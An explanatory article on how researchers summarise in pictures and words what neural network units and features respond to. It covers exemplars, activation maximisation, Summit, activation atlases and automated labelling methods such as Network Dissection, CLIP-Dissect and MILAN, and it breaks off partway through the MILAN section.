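# Summaries in words and pictures of what a neural network has learned

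## What is a summary of what a network has learned?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, often millions or billions, which a training process has adjusted until the program does its task well. A person can learn almost nothing by reading those numbers, so researchers make short summaries, in pictures, words or both, of what parts of the network respond to or how the whole network behaves. People use these summaries to predict what a network will do with untried inputs, and to check whether it gets right answers for reasons that will still apply in other settings. The field that produces them is called interpretability or explainability.

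### A unit for birds and poles

On the project page for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues show one small part of ResNet, a widely used network for recognising what is in a photograph. They found the photographs that made this part respond most strongly and marked the region in each that caused the response. They describe what those regions contain as "birds and poles".

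The part in question is a unit, which is one numbered component of a network, such as a neuron or a channel of an image model, whose output researchers can record. Units are grouped into layers, which an input passes through in order. The birds-and-poles unit is in layer 4, late in ResNet. Units in early layers often detect colours and edges, while some later ones respond to parts of objects or to whole categories. In the second layer of AlexNet, an older image network, Hernandez and colleagues found a unit that responds most to horizontal lines along the lower boundary of objects.

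For each input, a unit outputs a number called its activation. A feature is a property of the input that the unit responds to, and it can be more complex than a colour or an object. For example, one unit in a network for classifying scenes activates on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass with no animals nearby.

An exemplar is a real input, or a region of one, that strongly activates a unit or feature. Hernandez and colleagues define the exemplars of a unit *i* as all inputs *x* whose activation *f*ᵢ(*x*) exceeds a threshold *η*ᵢ. That set is too large to look at, so they keep the 15 images with the highest activation. Researchers can also generate or optimise an image until it strongly activates the unit, though this synthetic image may not resemble any photograph.

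A description is a phrase or sentence stating what a unit or feature responds to or does. People can write descriptions by hand, and MILAN, a system built by Hernandez and colleagues, writes them automatically after training on human examples. The human examples vary a good deal. Three people shown the same regions for another layer 4 unit wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". Average agreement between annotators ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across the seven networks in the collection, on a measure of similarity in meaning on which identical sentences score 1.

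### Units that respond to several things

Birds often sit on poles, so the phrase could mean that the ResNet unit responds to one kind of scene or to two unrelated things. A unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

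A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large set. Each feature is a direction across many units. The autoencoder approximates the list of activations *x* as *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …, where *b* is constant, each *d* is a feature's direction, and *f* is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. In their main example, Bricken and colleagues rewrote a layer of 512 neurons as 4,096 features, many of them easier to describe than the neurons.

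Researchers suspected that polysemantic units arise because networks represent more features than they have neurons, an idea called superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence, including the cat-and-car neuron. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation has one main function in roughly 90% of cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in a related model. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but point out that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

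A summary of a unit can also depend on whether it describes the unit's inputs or its effects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

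The argument over whether to summarize raw units or learned features is unsettled. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that Goodfire's figures on how few neurons a model needs come from a single model. In a test of 23 open models, larger models in a family needed more neurons for each word or word fragment, but a smaller share of their total. Whether 90% is right has yet to be tested in a separate labelling study. For now, a summary may describe either a raw unit or a learned feature, and a reader has to know which.

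### What a summary covers, and what it competes with

The phrase "birds and poles" is part of a global explanation, an account of how a model behaves in general, because it concerns every photograph that ResNet might receive. A local explanation covers one decision on one input. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the key features that govern galaxy formation as an example of global knowledge, and the reasons a bank rejected a particular loan application as an example of local knowledge. They expect global explanations to matter most for scientific understanding and for finding bias, and local explanations to matter most when someone needs a decision justified.

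Local and global explanations can support each other. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), machine learning researchers and practitioners tried to predict a model's answers. Those who received local explanations for each image as well as global ones scored 0.82 on average, significantly better than those who received only global ones.

The smallest global summaries cover one feature. Larger ones cover an output class, such as everything that leads an image classifier to output "dog sled". A reader of such a summary may discover a spurious feature, which accompanies the correct class in the training data but is not part of it. For example, if nearly every training photograph of a dog sled contains snow, a classifier can score well by detecting snow. The largest summaries cover a whole model's behaviour, such as how a game-playing agent acts when an enemy comes near. Small summaries cannot simply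 be combined into large ones. As Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge, the regions that activate a unit do not completely characterise its function in the network, and even a good description of a unit does not show whether the unit affects any output.

Pairing pictures with words takes more effort, both to make and to read, than several plainer formats. A one-word label takes the least. Evan Hernandez, quoted in MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, observes that "dog" might be accurate for many units in an image classifier but tell a reader little about one that responds to the left side of German shepherds' ears. A few exemplars without comment take only slightly more effort than a label. For a single decision, a saliency map is a heatmap marking the parts of the input that mattered to the output. A bright patch over a dog's head shows where the evidence is, but not whether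 it was the shape of the ears or the colour of the fur. For an agent, the plain alternative is a video of it acting, from which viewers must work out for themselves what it would do in other situations.

The last alternative is to give no explanation at all, which works better than it sounds. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), students studied examples of a model's inputs and answers without explanations, then predicted its answers to other inputs. They were right 62.7% of the time for a model that judged film reviews and 70.7% for one that estimated people's income. Each model had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. An explanation is worth giving only if it raises such figures. Of the five kinds of explanation tested, only LIME, which lists an input's properties with estimated weights, clearly did so for either model, adding 11 percentage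 points on the income task.

### Preference, forward prediction and faithfulness

People judge summaries by three standards. One is preference, which is whether they like the summary. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate explanations or to pick the better of two.

Forward prediction is a test in which someone uses an explanation to predict what the network will do on a new input. The prediction counts as correct if it matches the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a bird-identification study, a participant who names the bird correctly therefore fails whenever the model has misidentified it. The study records participants' confidence separately. Hase and Bansal test people on inputs other than the explained ones, because many explanations reveal the answer. They also balance the model's right and wrong answers so that nobody can succeed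 just by knowing the subject. Counterfactual simulation is a similar test, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines as predicting the model's behaviour on an altered input after seeing the original input, output and explanation.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of the network, whether or not people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring it, because anyone who could see that an explanation was true would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The evidence has to come from experiments on the network. For example, if a heatmap marks certain words as decisive, researchers can erase those words and see whether the decision changes. Such a check must be able to fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without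 Explaining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that methods explain nothing about a model if they produce the same explanation after its weights are randomised. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every summary discards information and will be wrong for some inputs, so the useful question is how often and where.

A summary can meet some of the standards and fail others. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier answers "dog sled" whenever the lower half of a photograph is mostly snow, whether or not it contains dogs. One summary shows huskies in harness above the words "teams of dogs pulling a sled". Viewers like it, and it even helps them predict the classifier's answers on ordinary winter photographs, because the dogs and the snow nearly always appear together. But it is false, and it will mislead anyone predicting the answer for huskies on a beach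 or for an empty ski slope. Another summary shows blurry white patches above the words "snow across the lower half". Few people would choose it over the huskies, yet it is true and gives the right prediction for both the beach and the slope. A complete printout of the classifier's weights would be more exact than either summary, but nobody could use it to predict the classifier's answers.

People's real preferences can be just as poor a guide to how useful an explanation is. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people's ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them.

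Researchers disagree about how closely forward prediction is tied to faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs, so it tests faithfulness by measuring the gain in the observer's accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) likewise treats predictability, by people or by AI judges, as a special case of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn when to distrust the model and do better at their task, although the heatmaps don't explain the model's decisions. The snow classifier suggests that successful prediction is evidence for an explanation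 only if the test includes inputs, like the beach, for which true and false explanations lead to different predictions.

### Why put words and pictures together

The case for pairing pictures with words is that they have different weaknesses. A picture holds more detail than any sentence, but a viewer cannot tell which detail activated the unit. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people looked at images for a sparse autoencoder feature from an image model and then described the feature. Most mentioned tree branches. One singled out texture and colour, another brown branches against a blue background, and a third the area around a bird's body, which might mean the animal's habitat or its size. A sentence commits a summary to one of these readings, which an experiment can then show to be wrong.

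A phrase such as "tree branches" doesn't specify whether bare trunks, drawings or a heap of twigs count, and a row of exemplars would answer some of that at a glance. Other properties can barely be put into words. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) presents a system that turns images into text before it labels a unit, and reports that the system probably misses purely visual properties such as contrast. Pictures can also expose a faulty description. One unit responds to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description of it leaves out the cupcakes, an omission that anyone looking at the exemplars would notice.

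Words and pictures can also complement each other in explaining a single decision. *Multimodal Explanations* (2018) pairs a sentence with a heatmap for each answer to a question about an image. When the question is whether the sky is cloudy, highlighting patches of sky explains little, but a short sentence can give the reason. For other questions, the highlighted region immediately shows something that is hard to put into words.

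Some psychological research supports pairing words with pictures. Allan Paivio's dual coding theory, first proposed in the late 1960s, holds that the mind processes verbal and non-verbal material through separate channels, and that people can use both when they recall something. But John Sweller and colleagues found that learners had trouble with worked examples that separated diagrams from their formulas, so words and pictures that are badly arranged may take up attention without helping much.

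A more serious reason for doubt is that the words and pictures in a summary often come from the same few exemplars. Hernandez and colleagues call their descriptions "partial" and potentially "noisy" because they reflect a unit's behaviour on a small, fixed number of inputs. If a unit also responds, more weakly, to something outside that set, the pictures and the sentence will both omit it, and their agreement will make the summary more convincing without making it any truer. Combining explanations doesn't reliably help either. Hase and Bansal merged four kinds, none of them pictures, into a composite that people rated among the best. It raised people's accuracy in predicting the model's output by 3.8 points on film reviews and 0.3 on incomes, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

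The idea that pairing pictures with words helps is therefore a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need to show one group of people only the pictures, another only the words, and a third both, then ask each group to predict the network's behaviour on inputs chosen to reveal errors in the summary.

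## How are the pictures chosen or made?

Researchers either search real images for exemplars or compute synthetic images. Both methods involve choices that a reader of the summary can't see, and different choices can make the same unit appear to respond to different things.

### Choosing exemplars

Researchers first run the network on a dataset and record the unit's activation for every image. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet, ResNet and Inception v1 apply the same small filter at every position, so a unit outputs a grid of activations for each image. Researchers pool each grid into one number, rank the images by it, keep the top *k*, and mask or crop each one to the region that activated the unit.

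The rule for pooling a unit's activations into one score can reverse the ranking of pictures. Suppose a unit outputs a 14 by 14 grid of activations. For a photograph containing one dog's ear, the activation is 10 at one position and 0 at the other 195. For a close-up of a rug, it is 2 everywhere. The ear ranks first if researchers take the maximum (10 to 2), but the rug ranks first if they take the average (2 to about 0.05). Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) chose the maximum in *SUMMIT* because an average may dampen the signal of a unit that matters.

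The dataset limits what the search can find. In *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, Xiao and Kreiman (2019) used ImageNet, a collection of over 1.4 million photographs. They estimated that the best of 10,000 or fewer images, whether drawn at random or from only ten categories, activates a unit much less than the best image in the whole collection does. Even the best photograph in the whole collection can activate a unit less than a generated image does. For one unit in a version of AlexNet, the best photograph gave an activation of 40.55, and an image they generated gave 72.42.

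The choice of *k* matters too. A viewer who sees only one exemplar can't tell which of its properties the others would share, and Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that people tended to predict activations better from nine images than from one. But a longer list includes images with weaker activations. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that strong activations are rare, so most of the images that pass a fixed threshold only just pass it, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of them. In their simulation, which used an artificial two-dimensional distribution, such a change altered the selection 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as it did when they weighted images gradually by activation. The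 size of the effect may differ for real photographs.

The last step is cropping, which removes distractions but can also remove the part of the image that explains the activation. Hernandez and colleagues mark the places where a unit's activation is in its top 1%. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the activation, and crops away parts that contributed less than 1% as much as the strongest. For a unit like the one that activates on grass near animals, keeping only the most active positions might leave just the grass, while cropping by contribution should keep the animals too.

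### Making an image from noise

The other method, activation maximisation, searches all possible images instead of a dataset. It looks for

*x*\* = arg max [*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)],

where *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for image *x*, *R*(*x*) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The network's own weights stay fixed and only the pixels change. Starting from random noise, a program computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the total fastest. It moves the pixels a small step that way and repeats this, often thousands of times. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes, this climb usually reaches a local peak and not the highest one. Different starting points can therefore give different pictures. When Xiao and Kreiman started a related search from ten random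 sets of images, the results differed pixel by pixel but had similar colours and shapes.

The idea dates from 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, gave the recipe that many researchers still follow. They argue that the method's main advantage over exemplars is that it can separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. For the birds-and-poles unit, a synthetic image full of feathers but with no pole would suggest that the poles were incidental.

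Without a penalty, gradient ascent produces an image of fine, meaningless patterns that activates the unit strongly. It will use any arrangement of pixels that raises the activation, and most possible arrangements look nothing like a photograph. Olah and colleagues traced part of the problem to layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They also saw a close link between the fine patterns and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They said they did not fully understand why the fine patterns form.

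Their article describes several remedies:

- **Frequency penalties** act directly on fine detail. One version makes *R*(*x*) the total difference between neighbouring pixels, and another blurs the image at every step. Both also weaken real edges.
- **Random transformations** move the image slightly before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops working when the image moves, while an eye or a wheel still activates the unit.
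- **A change of coordinates** makes each step adjust waves of different widths instead of single pixels, after rescaling them so that fine waves don't dominate. It also separates colours that usually vary together.

Plain optimisation gives one extreme image, which may show only one of the things a unit responds to. To show more of them, researchers optimise a batch of images together and add a diversity term, which penalises similarity between the images. For each image, Olah and colleagues computed a table of how strongly each pair of units in a layer responds at the same positions, which roughly captures texture. Their penalty is the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of images.

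For one unit in Inception v1, the plain method produced what looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. Some of the diverse images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. Olah and colleagues then checked the exemplars, which included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. For another unit, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars. But pushing the images to differ can also add things unrelated to the unit, such as the stray eyes that Olah and colleagues sometimes found.

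Every remedy makes it harder to know what the picture is evidence of. Olah and colleagues place the remedies on a scale from weak to strong constraints. Weak constraints leave noise, while strong ones, such as a second network trained to generate realistic images, bring back the misleading correlations of real photographs. It may also be unclear which details came from the network under study and which from the generator. Zhou and colleagues point out that *x*\* is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp[*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)], so the penalty works as an assumption about what images look like. A smoothness penalty, for example, yields smooth pictures whether or not the unit responds to smooth things. They add that the most probable image can be very unlike a typical image from the same distribution. Xiao and Kreiman's image for a "loudspeaker" unit had features reminiscent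 of loudspeakers but did not depict a realistic object.

Researchers still use this recipe on newer targets. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the random transformations to directions across many units, and *SALVE* (2025) combines them with a smoothness penalty to picture sparse autoencoder features. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a newer variant, MACO, which fixes how much of each wave an image contains and optimises only where the waves line up. This keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail close to that of photographs. Others have since revised the objective, as in VITAL, or replaced the penalty with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

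### A graph of one class: Summit

Inception v1 has thousands of units, so even perfect pictures of each would not show how the network recognises a fish. Summit summarises a whole output class instead of individual units. Hohman and colleagues built it in three steps for Inception v1 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

First, the program finds each unit's maximum activation for every image in a class. For each image, it keeps the strongest units in each layer until together they account for 3% of the layer's total, then counts how many images it kept each unit for. Second, it estimates how strongly units in one layer influence units in the next. A unit's activation grid is a sum of contributions from units in the previous layer. For each image, the program takes the maximum of each contribution and records the five largest for each unit, then counts how many images it recorded each contribution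 for. Third, it builds a graph with units as points and influences as links, and scores the points with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages by the links between them. It keeps the highest-scoring units in each layer.

The reader sees rows of synthetic images, one row per layer, joined by lines. A larger picture means the unit was among the strongest for more of the class's images, and a thicker line means more influence. Pointing at a unit brings up ten exemplars and four more synthetic images made with the diversity term. A separate map places classes near each other if they rely on similar units. In early layers the class "horsecart" lies near harvesters and snowploughs, in middle layers near bison and oxen, and in the last layer near machines again.

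The best-known example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish. The early layers of its graph contain many units for fingers, hands and people but none for fish or water. Units for scales and fish bodies appear only in the middle of the network, and no unit responds to a fish's eye, face or fins. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding the fish. The graph for lionfish, which have venomous spines and which people rarely hold, contains no units for people.

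This looks like a spurious feature, and the training photographs make that interpretation plausible. But Hohman and colleagues inferred it from activations and estimated influences, and didn't erase the hands to see whether the classifier still labeled the image "tench". Their method can also rank a unit as important just because it activates strongly. They found five units that activated strongly for every class, including one that responds to the border of the image, and had to exclude them and recompute all the graphs.

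Summit's counts leave out where in an image a unit activated and whether two units were active in the same images. If only a tenth of tench photographs showed the fish underwater, the units for those photographs might fall below the cut-off. Because the program records only the largest contributions, the graph doesn't show when one unit suppresses another.

Summit uses few words. It displays the names of classes and layers, but phrases such as "hands holding fish" are the researchers' interpretations of the pictures. Hohman and colleagues presented the system to researchers in industry and government and planned long-term studies, but they did not report testing whether it helps people predict what the classifier will do.

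### A map of a layer: activation atlases

Units rarely act alone, so Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) pictured combinations of them in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through Inception v1 and recorded the activations of all the units in a layer at one random position per photograph, which gave a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers each. The UMAP algorithm arranged the lists on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together. Carter and colleagues then divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell, and optimised a synthetic image to match each average.

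The result looks like a map of small pictures. In a middle layer, animal heads are at the top left, followed by fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, beaches and water. Text is on the opposite side, with people above it and round fruit further along. Atlases for different layers show textures early in the network and recognisable objects later.

Each cell is also labelled with the output class that its average activation most supports. The program estimates that support by multiplying each activation by the rate at which the class's score would change with it. The label therefore names a possible effect of the activation rather than describing the picture. For example, cells that show only water have labels such as "starfish" and "sea lion". In early layers, the labels are close to arbitrary because a texture alone favours no class.

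Carter and colleagues compared the activations behind "grey whale" and "great white shark" and found a cell on the shark side whose strongest label was "baseball". They guessed that the network used the same units for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink gums. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and changed the answer to the intended class about two times in five. The rate rose to about one in two when they could choose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with one of random noise to check that the patches weren't just covering up evidence for the original class.

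Unlike Summit's examples, these experiments test the summary against the network. They show that an atlas can lead a person to a correct and surprising prediction, but not how often, because Carter and colleagues picked the comparisons themselves, tested one model, and warned that some pictures in the atlas don't yield an effective patch.

Averaging hides variation within a cell, and a badly chosen grid can hide an important feature. The map also reflects the photographs used to make it. The people in it have uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspected came from the training data. Flattening hundreds of dimensions into two loses information about how units combine, and similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of different layers. Two atlases of slightly different models are therefore hard to compare.

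### Clusters of the regions a classifier needs

Godi, Carletti and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries*, used the classifier's output rather than its units. For each photograph of a class, their program searches for a mask covering the smallest region that, when blurred, nearly eliminates the classifier's confidence in that class. Earlier masks of this kind had soft edges. To sharpen them, the program adds a penalty proportional to *m*(1 − *m*) at each pixel, where *m* is the mask's value. The penalty is zero only when *m* is 0 or 1, so it favors masks that include or exclude each pixel completely. Blurring the resulting regions reduced confidence by 99.96% on average, compared with 99.74% for the soft masks.

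The program then matches parts of these regions across all the photographs of the class, groups similar parts and discards inconsistent groups. The reader sees a few sets of cut-out regions, with the shared part of each set in red. For AlexNet's "robin" class, one set shows heads, another shows bodies and a third shows legs.

Godi and colleagues used words afterwards, in two tests of whether each set has a clear meaning. In the first, an automatic tagger gave each photograph eight nouns. On average, photographs in the same set had more similar tags than random photographs of the same class, but the tagger worked on whole images rather than the highlighted parts. In the second, 50 people named each set from its regions. Their disagreement, measured from 0 (identical names) to 1 (no names in common), ranged from 0.01 for jeans and oboes to 0.68 for saxophones.

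The most common names people gave the three "cowboy hat" sets were "ear", "face" and "chin". The classifier may therefore rely more on the wearer than on the hat, though Godi and colleagues didn't test it on hats without heads. The naming study measures whether people agree about what the pictures show, not whether the pictures help them predict the classifier's answers.

Godi and colleagues also reported that more accurate networks produce more sets. AlexNet, which was right 57.1% of the time, averaged 5 sets per class, while a version of ResNet, which was right 76.2% of the time, averaged 6.33. The researchers took this as a sign that better networks recognise more parts, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only four networks and 18 classes. The sets also leave out any region that fails to match others, and the matching sometimes failed for cars facing in opposite directions.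 The sets don't show how the parts combine or whether the classifier needs all of them at once.

### What has replaced these tools

Recent tools still use maps and graphs, but they tend to show sparse autoencoder features or other learned concepts instead of averaged activations, and real image regions instead of synthetic ones. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive map that is the closest current counterpart of the activation atlas. It covers 32,000 sparse autoencoder features of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Each point is one feature, so no grid cell averages unrelated things. DINOv2 has no output classes to use as labels, so Fel and colleagues coloured the points by how much each feature contributes to classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth.

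The features reconstruct the model's activations with a fit of just over 88%, and the map omits the rest. The map also shows that some features that help to classify an object are active everywhere in the image except on the object. If an exemplar is masked to show only the active region, a reader will see only background and could easily conclude that the feature detects backgrounds.

SemanticLens, the system by Dreyer and colleagues, makes such a map searchable. It passes each unit's cropped exemplars through CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same numerical form, and averages the results. In their ImageNet experiments, 30 exemplars were enough for the average to stabilize. A user can then type a phrase and find the units whose exemplars match it. Dreyer and colleagues chose real images because synthetic ones often look unlike anything in the training data. Averaging has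 a drawback here too, since a unit that responds to two unrelated things gets one position somewhere between them.

Summit's graph has several successors. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) links concepts across layers and shows ten real image regions for each. In its example, a patch of red in an early layer contributes to "bird chest" in a later one, and helps identify a house finch even though most of the photograph is grey background. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) criticizes earlier graphs for covering only links relevant to a class, and builds its graphs from one or more chosen images instead.

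*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes graphs for models that take both images and text. The weight of each link is the activation of the first feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second, with the rest of the network held fixed at its values for one prompt. Human experts then reduce the graph to a readable circuit. The weights are more exact than Summit's counts, but each graph explains only one prompt, so a reader who wants to know how the model treats fish in general would have to compare many graphs.

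## How is a feature of a vision model put into words?

A person can look at a unit's exemplars and write down what they have in common, but a network may have thousands of units, so researchers have written programs to do this. Early programs choose a label from a fixed list. Later ones compose phrases, and some generate new images to check a phrase before accepting it.

### Labels from a fixed list

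In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well each unit detected labelled concepts. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts ranging from colours and materials to objects and scenes. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images, while the other labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers.

For each unit, the program sets a threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image, marks the positions above the threshold, and compares the marked area with the area of each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

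IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|,

where *M* is the area marked for the unit in an image, *L* is the area labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the images. It is the area that the two share, divided by the area that either of them covers. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and labelled it with the concept that gave that score.

Suppose a unit's marked area totals 1,000 pixels, the area labeled "bird" totals 3,000, and the two overlap by 400. Together they cover 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the score is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. The unit counts as a bird detector even though 600 of its 1,000 pixels lie outside any bird.

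The cut-off looks low partly because the score depends on the size of the concept. If a unit's marked area is 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even when every marked pixel lies inside the concept. A low score can therefore mean the unit detects only part of a large thing, such as the edge of a building. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

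Bau and colleagues also checked the labels with people, who saw 15 highlighted patches for each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The check covered units for which people had already accepted a human-written label. In the last convolutional layer, the first group accepted 71% of the program's labels, and a second group accepted 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The researchers blamed the gap in the first layer on Broden, which has too few concepts for simple colours and textures. A program that must choose from a list will also choose the nearest wrong label when the list lacks the right one, as when it chose "crosswalk" for a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

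Bau and colleagues used the same scores to test whether it makes sense to label single units. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which together carried the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Units therefore match nameable concepts much better than random directions do. The experiment doesn't settle the current argument about units and sparse autoencoder features, because those features are learned rather than random directions.

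### Combining labels with logic

A single label can't describe a unit that responds to both birds and poles. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) joined labels with AND, OR and NOT, and scored the resulting formulas in the same way. Suppose that in the invented example, "pole" covers 1,000 pixels and shares 200 with the unit, so its score is 200/1,800, or about 0.11. If no pixel is both bird and pole, "bird OR pole" covers 4,000 pixels and shares 600 with the unit. Its score is 600/4,400, or about 0.14, which is higher than the score for either word alone.

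There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the program keeps the ten best of each length, extends each by one concept, and again keeps the ten best. This can miss the best formula, because its opening part may score too low to be kept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) breaks the overlap score into smaller quantities, so that researchers can analyse in more detail what makes a formula fit. It also states a rule that earlier work had followed implicitly, that a formula can't cover a pixel that belongs to none of its concepts. This rule excludes descriptions such as "anything but grass".

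Mu and Andreas tested the method on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on scenes, which has 512 units. The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept per unit to 0.099 with up to ten. A longer formula has more ways to fit, including by luck, so some rise was almost certain, and the individual cases are more informative. One unit was labelled "bullring", with a score of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general, apart from football fields.

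The two researchers then inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand and judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination and 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Even a meaningful formula can be hard to read. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A reader would probably need the exemplars to work that out. In 28 of the 88 meaningful cases, the words in the formula had no obvious connection to each other, although the images did.

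They also found that the better a unit's formula fitted, the more accurate the classifier tended to be on images that activated the unit, though the correlation was modest (0.31). As with activation atlases, the descriptions helped people design patches that would change the classifier's answer when pasted into a photograph.

Both methods need images with pixel-level labels, which are expensive to produce. *CoSy* (2024), which presents a benchmark for comparing descriptions, points out that both also apply mainly to convolutional units.

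### Matching units to words through CLIP

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes the need for pixel labels by using CLIP, the image-text model that SemanticLens also uses. A user supplies any set of images and any list of words, and CLIP scores how well each word matches each image. The program records the unit's average activation on each image, then picks the word whose scores across the images most closely track those activations.

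The measure of "in step" makes a large difference. Cosine similarity, the obvious choice, performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The measure that worked best scores a word *t* as

log ∏ [1 + *q*(*x*)(*p*(*t* | *x*) − 1)] − *λ* log *p*(*t*),

where *q*(*x*) is the probability that image *x* belongs among the unit's exemplars, *p*(*t* | *x*) is CLIP's probability for the word given the image, and the product runs over all the images. If *q*(*x*) is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the image has no effect. If *q*(*x*) is 1, the bracket equals *p*(*t* | *x*) and the image counts in full. The last term lowers the score of words that would suit almost any image.

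Hidden units have no official names to compare labels with, so Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on output units, each of which stands for a known class. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, they scored how similar each label was in meaning to the class name. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.53, Network Dissection 0.30 and MILAN 0.28. The test suits a method that outputs single words, because many class names are short nouns. CLIP-Dissect also did better than Network Dissection on a scene classifier when both used Broden's images and concepts, giving the exact class name for 58% of 267 units compared with 44%, so a longer word list doesn't fully explain its advantage.

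The choice of word list still matters. The average score on ImageNet fell from 0.53 to 0.42 when the list had 3,000 common English words instead of 20,000, and rose to 0.97 when the list was the class names themselves. Hidden units have no such list of correct answers. Oikarinen and Weng judged that the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units were a good match 65.5% of the time.

The method took only four minutes to label five layers of a ResNet. But it does not use information about where in an image a unit is active, and it sometimes labels the unit with a concept that is too abstract.

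### Learning from people's descriptions: MILAN

CLIP-Dissect chooses from a list, so it can pick "bird" or "pole" but can't describe how the two are related unless a user has added a longer phrase that does. MILAN composes its own phrases. To train it, Hernandez and colleagues needed descriptions of what several image regions have in common, which ordinary captions don't provide because they describe one whole scene. They collected exemplars for about 20,000 units in seven networks, including classifiers and image generators. Three people described each unit's exemplars, which gave about 60,000 descriptions.

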